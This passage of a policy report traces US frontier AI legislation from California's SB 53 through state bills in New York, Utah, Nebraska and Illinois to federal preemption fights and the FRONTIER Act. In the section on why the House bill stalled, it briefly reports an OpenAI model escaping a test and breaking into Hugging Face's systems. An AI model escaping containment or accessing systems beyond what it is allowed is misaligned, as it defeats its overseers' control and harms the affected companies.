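The bill briefly became stronger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed further changes for its hearing on 16 July. These would require yearly outside audits from 2030, which would give a young auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat. The changes would exempt developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid burdening small startups.

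The broad coalition behind the bill included the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research and the Tech Oversight Project's California branch. The list of supporters overstates their number, because Encode appears on it three times under slightly different names. Omidyar Network, which funds some of the other supporters, also praised the bill, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

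Anthropic was the most useful new ally. Its letter of support contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and would stop competition from pushing them to cut back on safety. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to support the bill, which would cost it little and bind its rivals. Even so, its support made it harder to argue that no frontier developer could accept the rules.

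### What the sponsors gave up

The letter also mentions a confidential reporting arrangement added to the bill only on 5 September, so Anthropic endorsed a weaker text than the one the committee approved in July. The September amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed the audits. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 before and after these changes.

| Duty or power | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 after the July changes | SB 53 as signed |
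|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those spending over $100 million to train a model with 10^26 operations | Those using 10^26 operations and earning over $100 million a year | Those using 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a full shutdown capability | Developer publishes and carries out its own plan | Same, with less detail |
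| Releasing a model | Risk assessment first, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish the results of risk assessments | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days, but fewer incidents count |
| Updating the law's scope | New state board, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after advice from the technology department |
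| Cloud companies | Must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty | No duty |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who deal with safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the fine, which attracted the most attention. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The July text required developers to report any unauthorised access to the weights. The final text requires a report only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt.

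The amendments also reduced what the public would learn about models that companies use internally before release. The July version of the bill required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risks from this use. The signed law lets them send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead. The committee noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

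One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July version to more than 50 in the final version.

The committee wrote that the amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener later thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation", so Newsom's office probably contributed to the weakening too. It is unclear who insisted on which cut.

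Despite the concessions, three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They said a $1 million fine was excessive for what could be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

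The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September (California Legislature, 2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom boasted that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California, which helps to explain Newsom's caution.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the size of the models it covered probably mattered less to him than its ban on release, heavy fines and new regulator, all of which were gone from SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but he signed SB 53, which places most of its duties on an even smaller group of developers. The trade associations had raised this problem before he signed, giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model.

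Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called the law the end of a "multi-year campaign". The sponsors had won published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but had given up every provision that would have let anyone outside a company stop a release or routinely check that the company was keeping its promises.

### New York's RAISE Act: bargaining after the vote

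Supporters of New York's RAISE Act passed a strong bill first and negotiated afterwards. Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes carried the bill, and the Tech Oversight Project and parents who had campaigned on online safety publicly supported it. New York has no formal equivalent of California's sponsor organisations, so it is harder to tell which outside groups helped draft the bill.

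The legislature approved the bill in June 2025, before SB 53 had most of its final content. Like SB 53, it required developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it gave them 72 hours to report rather than SB 53's 15 days, and it protected contractors as well as employees who raised concerns. It also required independent audits and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones.

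Governor Kathy Hochul then had until December to decide. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it the following year, which gives the governor considerable power over the text after both chambers have voted. Companies can concentrate their lobbying on one office, and the bargaining is private. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the audit requirement "was quietly stripped after months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence".

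Newsom signed SB 53 during these negotiations, and the amended RAISE Act closely resembles it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, shows that both laws use the same computing threshold and cover large developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Hochul's deal also cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept New York's 72-hour deadline. The AI Law Wiki records that the amending bill, S 8828, became law in March 2026.

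The concessions Wiener made to get his bill past Newsom therefore seem to have weakened New York's law as well. Once California had a law, companies could ask Hochul for the same terms and argue for them on grounds of consistency. The RAISE Act's supporters had little besides public pressure to use in response, and the parents' letter in December could do more to get the bill signed than to save any particular clause.

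Most of the stronger provisions in New York's bill were dropped, even though passing a strong bill first in principle gives its supporters more to trade. In California, the Assembly committee listed the concessions before the final vote, which at least left a public record that anyone can compare with what the sponsors had asked for.

### Utah: a bill the White House called unfixable

Encode and Secure AI Project then took the campaign to Republican states. A law there would have shown that frontier AI rules had Republican support too, and Republicans in Congress might have hesitated to override it. But Republican legislators have more reason than Democrats to listen to a Republican White House.

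In Utah, the two groups found a willing legislator in Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. They registered lobbyists in the months before he introduced his bill, HB 286, according to the Washington Examiner. Encode also gave $10,000 to his campaign in January 2026, days before he introduced it. A 501(c)(3) charity may not donate to a campaign, so the money must have come from a part of Encode with a different legal form.

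The timing does not show that Encode bought the bill, because legislators often work on a bill for months before introducing it, and groups tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them. But the gift made it easier for critics to portray a Republican's child safety bill as the work of left-wing donors, as the Washington Examiner did in April.

HB 286 was less demanding than SB 1047. It required frontier developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children, report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. PPC Land reported that the bill capped penalties at $1 million. Fiefia told a House committee that he was not trying to control how companies developed their models. "Tell us how you're going to keep the public safe," he said, "and then if there's an incident, you report it."

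Encode commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill and used the results in mass text messages asking voters to pressure their representatives. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also endorsed the bill. Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* that the House committee approved it unanimously.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Axios reported that the memo went to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate, although the bill was still in the House. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a commentary critical of the White House's AI adviser, officials also spoke to Fiefia several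 times and told him that no change would be enough.

In California, opponents had said what changes would make them drop their objections, though the sponsors never made all of them. The White House did not explain its objections to HB 286, so Fiefia could not amend the bill to address them. KUER (2026) reported that the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had made an exception for state laws on child safety, which was a large part of the bill.

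A group of Republican state lawmakers wrote that they were "deeply concerned" by officials' efforts to make Utah and other states abandon such laws, according to Mintz (2026). ParentsRISE!, an online safety campaign group, called the bill "the bare minimum". Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, had argued before the dispute that states should protect children from AI, but the bill never reached him.

Mike Schultz, the Speaker of the House, said he understood the administration's concerns and would keep studying the bill. The bill never came to a floor vote, as NPR reported in *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Schultz promised to move ahead with another of Fiefia's bills, which would make companion chatbots remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a person. The House passed that bill.

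### Nebraska and Tennessee

In Nebraska, Encode and Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in early January 2026, days before Senator Tanya Storer, a Republican, introduced LB 1083 on 15 January. The two groups used the same law firm and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March, not counting their own staff's time. Storer said in her *Introducer's Statement of Intent* (Nebraska Legislature, 2026) that the bill would cover both the most widely used chatbots and the most advanced AI systems.

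The Nebraska Legislature's record of the committee hearing on LB 1083 lists testimony in favour from Secure AI Project, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Attorney General's office, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. It lists no opponents. Storer made the bill her priority bill, which improved its chance of reaching the floor, and the committee approved it 7 to 0.

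Nebraska's LB1083 reached the floor agenda only on 24 March. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) shows no further progress before 17 April, when the legislature postponed it indefinitely, ending its chances for the session. Nebraska has only one legislative chamber, so the bill had fewer votes to survive than it would have had in any other state. It may have run out of time. The Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration had tried to stop the Nebraska bill too, but did not describe how, so it is hard to say whether this made a difference.

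As in Utah, child safety bills did better than frontier AI bills. Mike Jacobson, who chaired the committee that heard LB 1083, also sponsored a bill on behalf of Governor Jim Pillen. It combined privacy rules for farm data with a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. Pillen approved it on 14 April, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), three days before Storer's bill died.

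Both LB 1083 and HB 286 combined rules on catastrophic risk with rules to protect children. This helped the groups recruit parents and religious conservatives, who might not have turned out for a bill about biological weapons. But once a separate chatbot bill was available, legislators could vote to protect children without opposing frontier developers or the White House.

In Tennessee, the two groups again registered lobbyists before two Republicans introduced a bill requiring AI companies to publish detailed safety plans. They apparently shared a law firm there too. They ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which publicised a commissioned poll showing overwhelming support. The organisations behind the campaign were based in Washington and San Francisco, according to the Washington Examiner, though its name suggests a group of local residents. Readers can't rely on the name to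 learn who runs it, which is also true of Patriot Voices on the other side.

The Tennessee bill was still moving through the legislature in April but does not seem to have become law. In October, AEI counted only California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws.

These three campaigns used most of the methods that had worked in California, but none produced a frontier law. The obstacle in Utah was the White House, which would not negotiate with a legislator from its own party. Newsom's veto had delayed the California sponsors by a year, but his veto message and his experts' report gave them an idea of what he would sign.

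### Illinois: audits return

Illinois was more promising because Democrats controlled its government and Governor JB Pritzker had little reason to defer to the White House. OpenAI also wanted a third large state to adopt rules like California's and New York's. According to the nonprofit news service Capitol News Illinois, state lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market. Identical laws there could therefore serve as a national standard.

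Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored SB 315, and Scott Wisor, Secure AI Project's policy director, helped shape it. Edly-Allen's proposal became public on 13 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 the following week (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). The House approved it 110 to 0, and Pritzker signed it on 6 July, less than eight weeks after the announcement.

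OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, though it went further than California's law by requiring an outside audit every year. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, objected that this broke an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework. He also called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups. The requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which few startups have, but Kudon argued that more companies would exceed that threshold as the industry grew.

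The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, objected that nothing in the bill's first version would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. In response, the sponsors amended the bill to set out who could perform an audit, what it had to include and how to protect confidential information. TechNet was still unhappy because no national standards existed for judging AI safety compliance.

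Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency contributed to the amendments, which also postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028. The amendments made clear that the law created no new civil liability, so injured people gained no new right to sue. Supporters accepted these concessions but kept the audits that California's sponsors had dropped and New York's governor had removed.

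The law came out close to its two predecessors in other respects, with the same computing and revenue thresholds.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100-person threshold | More than 50 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
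| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Capitol News Illinois reported that New York had kept a requirement for a single audit of developers that newly qualified as large, but NYU Stern and CSIS both say the requirement was removed.

Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is any good. Wisor gave the example of a company that takes the four steps it promised, but whose model is "still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wanted later laws to have outsiders judge a model's risks and whether it was ready for release, which would revive part of what SB 1047 attempted.

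Illinois kept its audit requirement largely because the opposition was divided. NYU Stern described a "fierce tech lobby" against the bill that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Because these two leading developers supported the bill, legislators had little reason to believe it would drive the industry away. Their support also limited the bill, since they had helped to amend it and it let them set their own safety thresholds.

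Connecticut's legislature also passed some provisions on frontier models in 2026 as part of a broader AI bill, though AEI did not include the state in its October count.

By mid-September 2026, Newsom had signed several new bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). On the first day of the next session, in December, legislators introduced more, including proposals on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, welcomed them and called for "serious laws in time". Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any of these bills that pass.

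## Fighting over federal override of state AI laws

Congress can make state AI laws unenforceable by overriding them with federal law. In 2025, supporters of an override tried twice to include one in a large bill on another subject, and failed both times. President Trump then tried to discourage state laws by executive order. In 2026, members of Congress began to offer federal safety requirements in exchange for limiting state powers, and the groups that had fought the earlier attempts together started to disagree.

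### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that singled out AI, without putting federal rules in their place. Using a budget bill let Republicans avoid the 60-vote threshold in the Senate, but the Byrd rule allows any senator to challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

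On 19 May, more than 140 organisations, including the Alphabet Workers Union, the American Federation of Musicians, Mozilla and Public Citizen, wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ban, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). Two days later, Common Sense Media (2025) published another letter to congressional leaders from 77 groups, which it led together with Encode, the children's advocacy group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. These groups wrote mostly about children and warned that the ban would also stop future state laws on sexualised AI companions, recommendation algorithms and whistleblowers. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, added that the ban was "policy and not budget-related", which is the objection a senator would have to raise to challenge it under the Byrd rule.

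The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, despite both letters. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against it if she had. Because the margin was one vote, warning her office earlier might have helped more than adding signatures to the letters.

The industry campaigned most visibly in the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) described the ban as a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen shared posts in favour of it, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, called it "absolutely critical". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, also supported it. But most companies left the lobbying to trade associations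 such as the Chamber of Commerce, so the public record does not show how much any one company spent on it.

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had to make the ban look like a budget measure. Instead of forbidding states from enforcing their AI laws, his version required them to pause enforcement if they wanted new federal broadband money, eventually a $500 million fund. Democrats argued that the wording also put at risk the much larger sums Congress had already promised states for broadband. Cruz later specified that states could keep "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection rules that also affected AI.

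These changes did not satisfy enough Republicans. Every Democrat opposed the tax bill, so Republicans could lose only three of their own senators, and Bloomberg Government found at least four with reservations about the ban. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to remove the ban. Tennessee had recently passed a law to protect musicians from unauthorised AI imitations, which gave Blackburn a local reason to object. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep innovating, while Ron Johnson of Wisconsin objected mainly to the length of the freeze.

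On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and let states still enforce laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Those laws would be exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Advocates for children attacked the deal because a company could argue in court that a child safety law was too burdensome to qualify. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill.

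The margin overstates how many senators opposed an override. Cruz voted to remove his own provision after he lost the deal, and other supporters had no reason to go on record for a proposal that was about to fail. A few days earlier, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Bloomberg Government that some version of the ban would probably become "a mainstay in any serious AI legislation going forward".

### The defence bill

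In November 2025 Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and President Trump publicly urged Congress to adopt a single federal standard. The defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so unlike the budget bill it could not pass without Democrats. Supporters of the ban counted on members of both parties to accept it rather than hold up money for the military.

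Demand Progress again organised the opposition, this time with a letter signed by more than 250 organisations. They included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Friends of the Earth, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Tech Oversight Project. The letter's central passage, which covers subjects from rents and civil rights to cyberattacks and biological weapons, repeats the May letter word for word. Because they reused it, the organisers did not have to negotiate a new text with hundreds of groups while House and Senate leaders were settling the final bill.

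Opposition to the ban extended well beyond the groups organised by Emily Peterson-Cassin, Demand Progress' policy director. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing it, and Republicans including Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, spoke against it. But Peterson-Cassin overstated her case when she said that only "Big Tech executives" and the allies they had bought wanted the ban. Startup lobbyists and some market-oriented scholars wanted it for their own reasons.

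In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure and that its supporters would look for another. The final bill did not include the measure. Congress held no recorded vote on it, so it is unclear how many members opposed it or why.

### What it takes to stop a bill

A group trying to stop a law has to work to its opponents' timetable, while one trying to pass a law can choose its sponsor and spend a year on the text. In both 2025 fights, groups opposing the override had to spot a short passage in a very long bill, or hear that leaders were thinking of adding one, and then gather allies within days. Organisations with paid staff in Washington and an existing list of partners can do this much more easily than new ones, which helps explain why Demand Progress was repeatedly the organiser.

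The opponents also needed votes from the Republican majority, but most of the groups that signed the letters had little influence over its senators. Tennessee's musicians, Republican governors and the Heritage Foundation had more. A mass letter could show undecided members that the ban was unpopular and give reporters a number of signers to cite, but the Senate outcome depended on a handful of Republicans willing to defy their leaders.

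Opponents of the moratorium could assemble a large coalition more easily because its members did not have to agree on an alternative. A union worried about jobs and a group worried about engineered pandemics could sign the same letter, since both would lose something if Congress froze state law. To pass legislation, such groups have to decide which protections they would give up to get others. The moratorium's opponents did not face that choice in 2025 because its sponsors offered them almost nothing in exchange.

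This kind of campaign can only hold off an override until its supporters find another suitable bill, and a single loss is enough for the override to become law. Even when the campaign succeeds, federal law stays unchanged.

### The executive order of December 2025

An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so a coalition built to influence legislators could do little about the one that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order told federal officials to put pressure on states in several ways:

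- The Attorney General was to form an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state laws that it considered onerous.
- States with such laws could lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.
- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, were to examine whether their existing powers could displace state rules.
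- The President's advisers were to draft legislation for a national framework that would override conflicting state laws.

The order's exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI applied to the legislation that the advisers were to draft. They did not prevent the government from opposing state laws on those subjects. In February 2026, the White House opposed a Utah bill that was largely about children.

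The President cannot cancel a state law by order. The task force, which the Justice Department set up in January 2026, has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule. One theory in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Two Supreme Court cases about California pork laws show that such challenges are harder to win without a federal statute that overrides state law. California lost the slaughterhouse case that Bullock cites because a federal statute expressly barred additional state rules. In 2023 it won against pork producers who challenged its law on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold in the state. The producers had no such statute and relied on the burden on interstate commerce.

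The threat did not stop the large Democratic states. New York completed its RAISE Act amendments in March 2026, and Illinois passed its frontier law in May. Bullock wrote that California's SB 53 had by then been in effect for just over five months. The order may have discouraged legislators more in Republican states, but this is hard to confirm because there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

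Blackburn, who had defeated the 2025 moratorium, drafted one of the first bills in response to the President's call for a national framework. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the bill would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users and require regular risk assessments. She was now willing to limit state power, but only in exchange for the kind of federal duties that the 2025 moratorium had lacked.

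### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Bullock reports that Lori Trahan agreed partly because of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed officials in April 2026. On 4 June the two published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) presented it as a response to the White House's request for a federal standard.

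The draft's three-year override would have covered state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. In return, the draft offered much more than the 2025 moratorium had. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, hire licensed auditors, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that evaluates AI models, would have received up to $100 million a year and licensed the auditors.

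Other parts were meant to attract labour and its allies. Employers that announced mass layoffs would have had to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate the share of job losses it caused. But the draft contained no money for the displaced workers, only a study of how an assistance programme might work. Unions would have given up state protections against workplace AI, or at least risked losing some, in return for better information.

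One clause would have affected outside funding of government staff. Before an outside fellow did AI-related work for a federal agency, the fellow and the agency's head would both have had to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning decisions that only officials may take. Fellows paid through programmes like Horizon's could still have advised agencies. The summary mentions agencies but not congressional offices, where critics had worried most about such fellows' influence.

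Before the draft was published, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, was already advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, to urge her to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation", according to Roll Call. That phrase described the 2025 moratorium better than the new draft, which left laws on the use of AI in place. The group's president, Brad Carson, called an override a "generational mistake". On the day of publication, the House Democrats' own AI commission rejected the draft, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) also reported opposition from unions and consumer advocates.

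More than 130 organisations signed a joint letter on the draft, about half as many as signed the letter of November 2025. Some groups now had something to lose by rejecting the draft outright. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts". A strong enough federal law could pass that test, so his position differs from a general defence of state power.

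Bullock thought most AI safety advocates, and many child safety advocates, would support the bill or stay neutral if the sponsors limited the override to subjects the federal law covered. He also pointed out that the draft made a political mistake by threatening state child safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in exchange for frontier AI rules that gave those supporters nothing.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

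Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft in seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They kept mainly the parts that fell under the House commerce committee and dropped the sections on jobs, education and research. The table compares the duties in the June summary with those in *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

| Clause | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
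|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Check that a developer follows its framework | Licensed auditors | An independent audit every year |
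| Check that the framework is good enough | Licensed auditors, for every large developer | Licensed auditors, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Dangerous models | No power to suspend them | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against those who report violations, with double back pay if it happens | No protection |
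| Maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |

The new thresholds closed a gap in the June draft, which did not cover companies that spent heavily but earned little. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* called this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing it and disclose serious incidents, whatever their revenue.

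The most demanding audits would apply to fewer companies than before, roughly five according to the same post. Their auditors must be able to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An auditor can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives auditors a clearer reason to be strict with the companies that pay them than Illinois's law does.

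The emergency power has limits too. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding that the danger continues. The company can demand a hearing where the government must justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors thus gave the government a stronger power than it had when it used export controls against Fable 5, but they also made it harder for officials to improvise restrictions.

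Bullock criticised the June draft's whistleblower section for protecting only employees who reported a violation of federal law, and not those who warned of a serious but lawful danger. Trahan's office told him that it might fix this, but the July bill had no whistleblower section, probably because employment law belongs to a different House committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation listed the omission among the changes it considered critical.

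The July bill's override was narrower, but its sponsors clearly meant it to displace existing laws as well as future ones. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is meant to override.

The narrower override changed some minds, as Bullock had predicted. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, he called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, considered it "a step in the right direction", although Encode had signed the July 2025 letter against any preemption. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked the bill because it would leave all but a few frontier companies alone. The Alliance for a Better Future, the pro-AI group that later supported Susan Collins, also praised it.

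The comments published by the sponsor's office show that the sponsors had found some support among both people who wanted strict rules and people who wanted light ones, which nobody had managed with the moratorium. The office naturally chose the friendliest comments it could find, however. Calvin also said that important issues remained, and he did not endorse the bill. Two of the organisations quoted, AVERI and Fathom, specialise in independent verification, so making it compulsory would advance their main cause.

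### Why the House bill stalled

In the week of the bill's introduction that summer, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident helped the bill's sponsors. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Another co-sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. He also pressed for a September markup, at which a committee would amend the bill and vote on it.

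The shocking incident was not enough to move the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) through committee. The House referred the bill to its commerce and science committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further step by September. The sponsors were fairly junior members, and Bullock saw no sign in June that either party's leaders supported them. Their bill was also competing with dozens of other AI bills in the two chambers, by Bullis's (2026) count in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

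On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The same day, other supporters of regulation asked Senate leaders to change their terms, in the letter from 20 organisations calling for a federal floor.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could not make every change that groups wanted without losing other supporters. AVERI asked them to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready, which would leave companies under overlapping rules for longer. Americans for Responsible Innovation went further, arguing in its principles for a federal law that the government should audit AI first and hand over the work gradually, because a private auditing market did not exist yet. But Hammond had praised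 the bill for relying on private verifiers and keeping the government's role light.

### The Senate talks of September

The Senate plan Stan described was more ambitious than the FRONTIER Act because it combined its override of state laws with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It goes further than a duty to publish a safety framework, because a company that publishes an honest but inadequate plan could still break the law. The power to block models would also have revived something close to the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models in SB 1047, which never became law. A year earlier, Cruz had tried to freeze state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. He was now negotiating over whether the federal government should be able to block a model.

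His change of position gave the groups a harder decision than in 2025, when defeating the moratorium had only required showing that it would remove protections. If the Senate plan had become a bill, AI safety groups would have had to weigh a federal power that no state has against the loss of state laws that had taken them years to pass. Groups concerned with hiring, rents or chatbots might have gained little from that power, depending on how much the duty of care covered.

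The talks did not produce a law before the November election. This should not count as a third victory for the coalition that defeated the two attempts in 2025, because the negotiators also disagreed about safety testing.

### The proposals of 19 November

Sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her revisions would keep state laws stronger than the federal rules. An outline of the SAFE AI Act appeared the same day and took the same approach.

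The table shows what each version of the Obernolte–Trahan plan would probably do to particular state rules. The June column follows Bullock's reading of the draft. The last column assumes the revised bill does not affect subjects that the July bill left to the states.

| State rule | June draft | July bill | November revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: publish a safety framework | Suspended for three years | Displaced with no end date | Stays where it is stricter |
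| New York: report serious incidents within 72 hours | Suspended for three years | Displaced with no end date | Stays if the federal deadline is longer |
| Illinois: outside audit every year | Suspended for three years | Displaced with no end date | Stays if it counts as stronger |
| California: publish summaries of training data | Suspended for three years | Stays | Stays |
| Texas: no building of AI systems to produce child abuse material | Almost certainly suspended | Stays | Stays |
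| Idaho: child safety rules for chatbots | Possibly suspended | Stays | Stays |

It will sometimes be hard to tell which law is stronger. Illinois requires every large developer to hire an auditor each year, but it does not license auditors. A federal system might have stricter auditors but examine fewer companies. If the final text does not say whether to compare the two systems as a whole or clause by clause, companies and states will probably ask the courts to decide.

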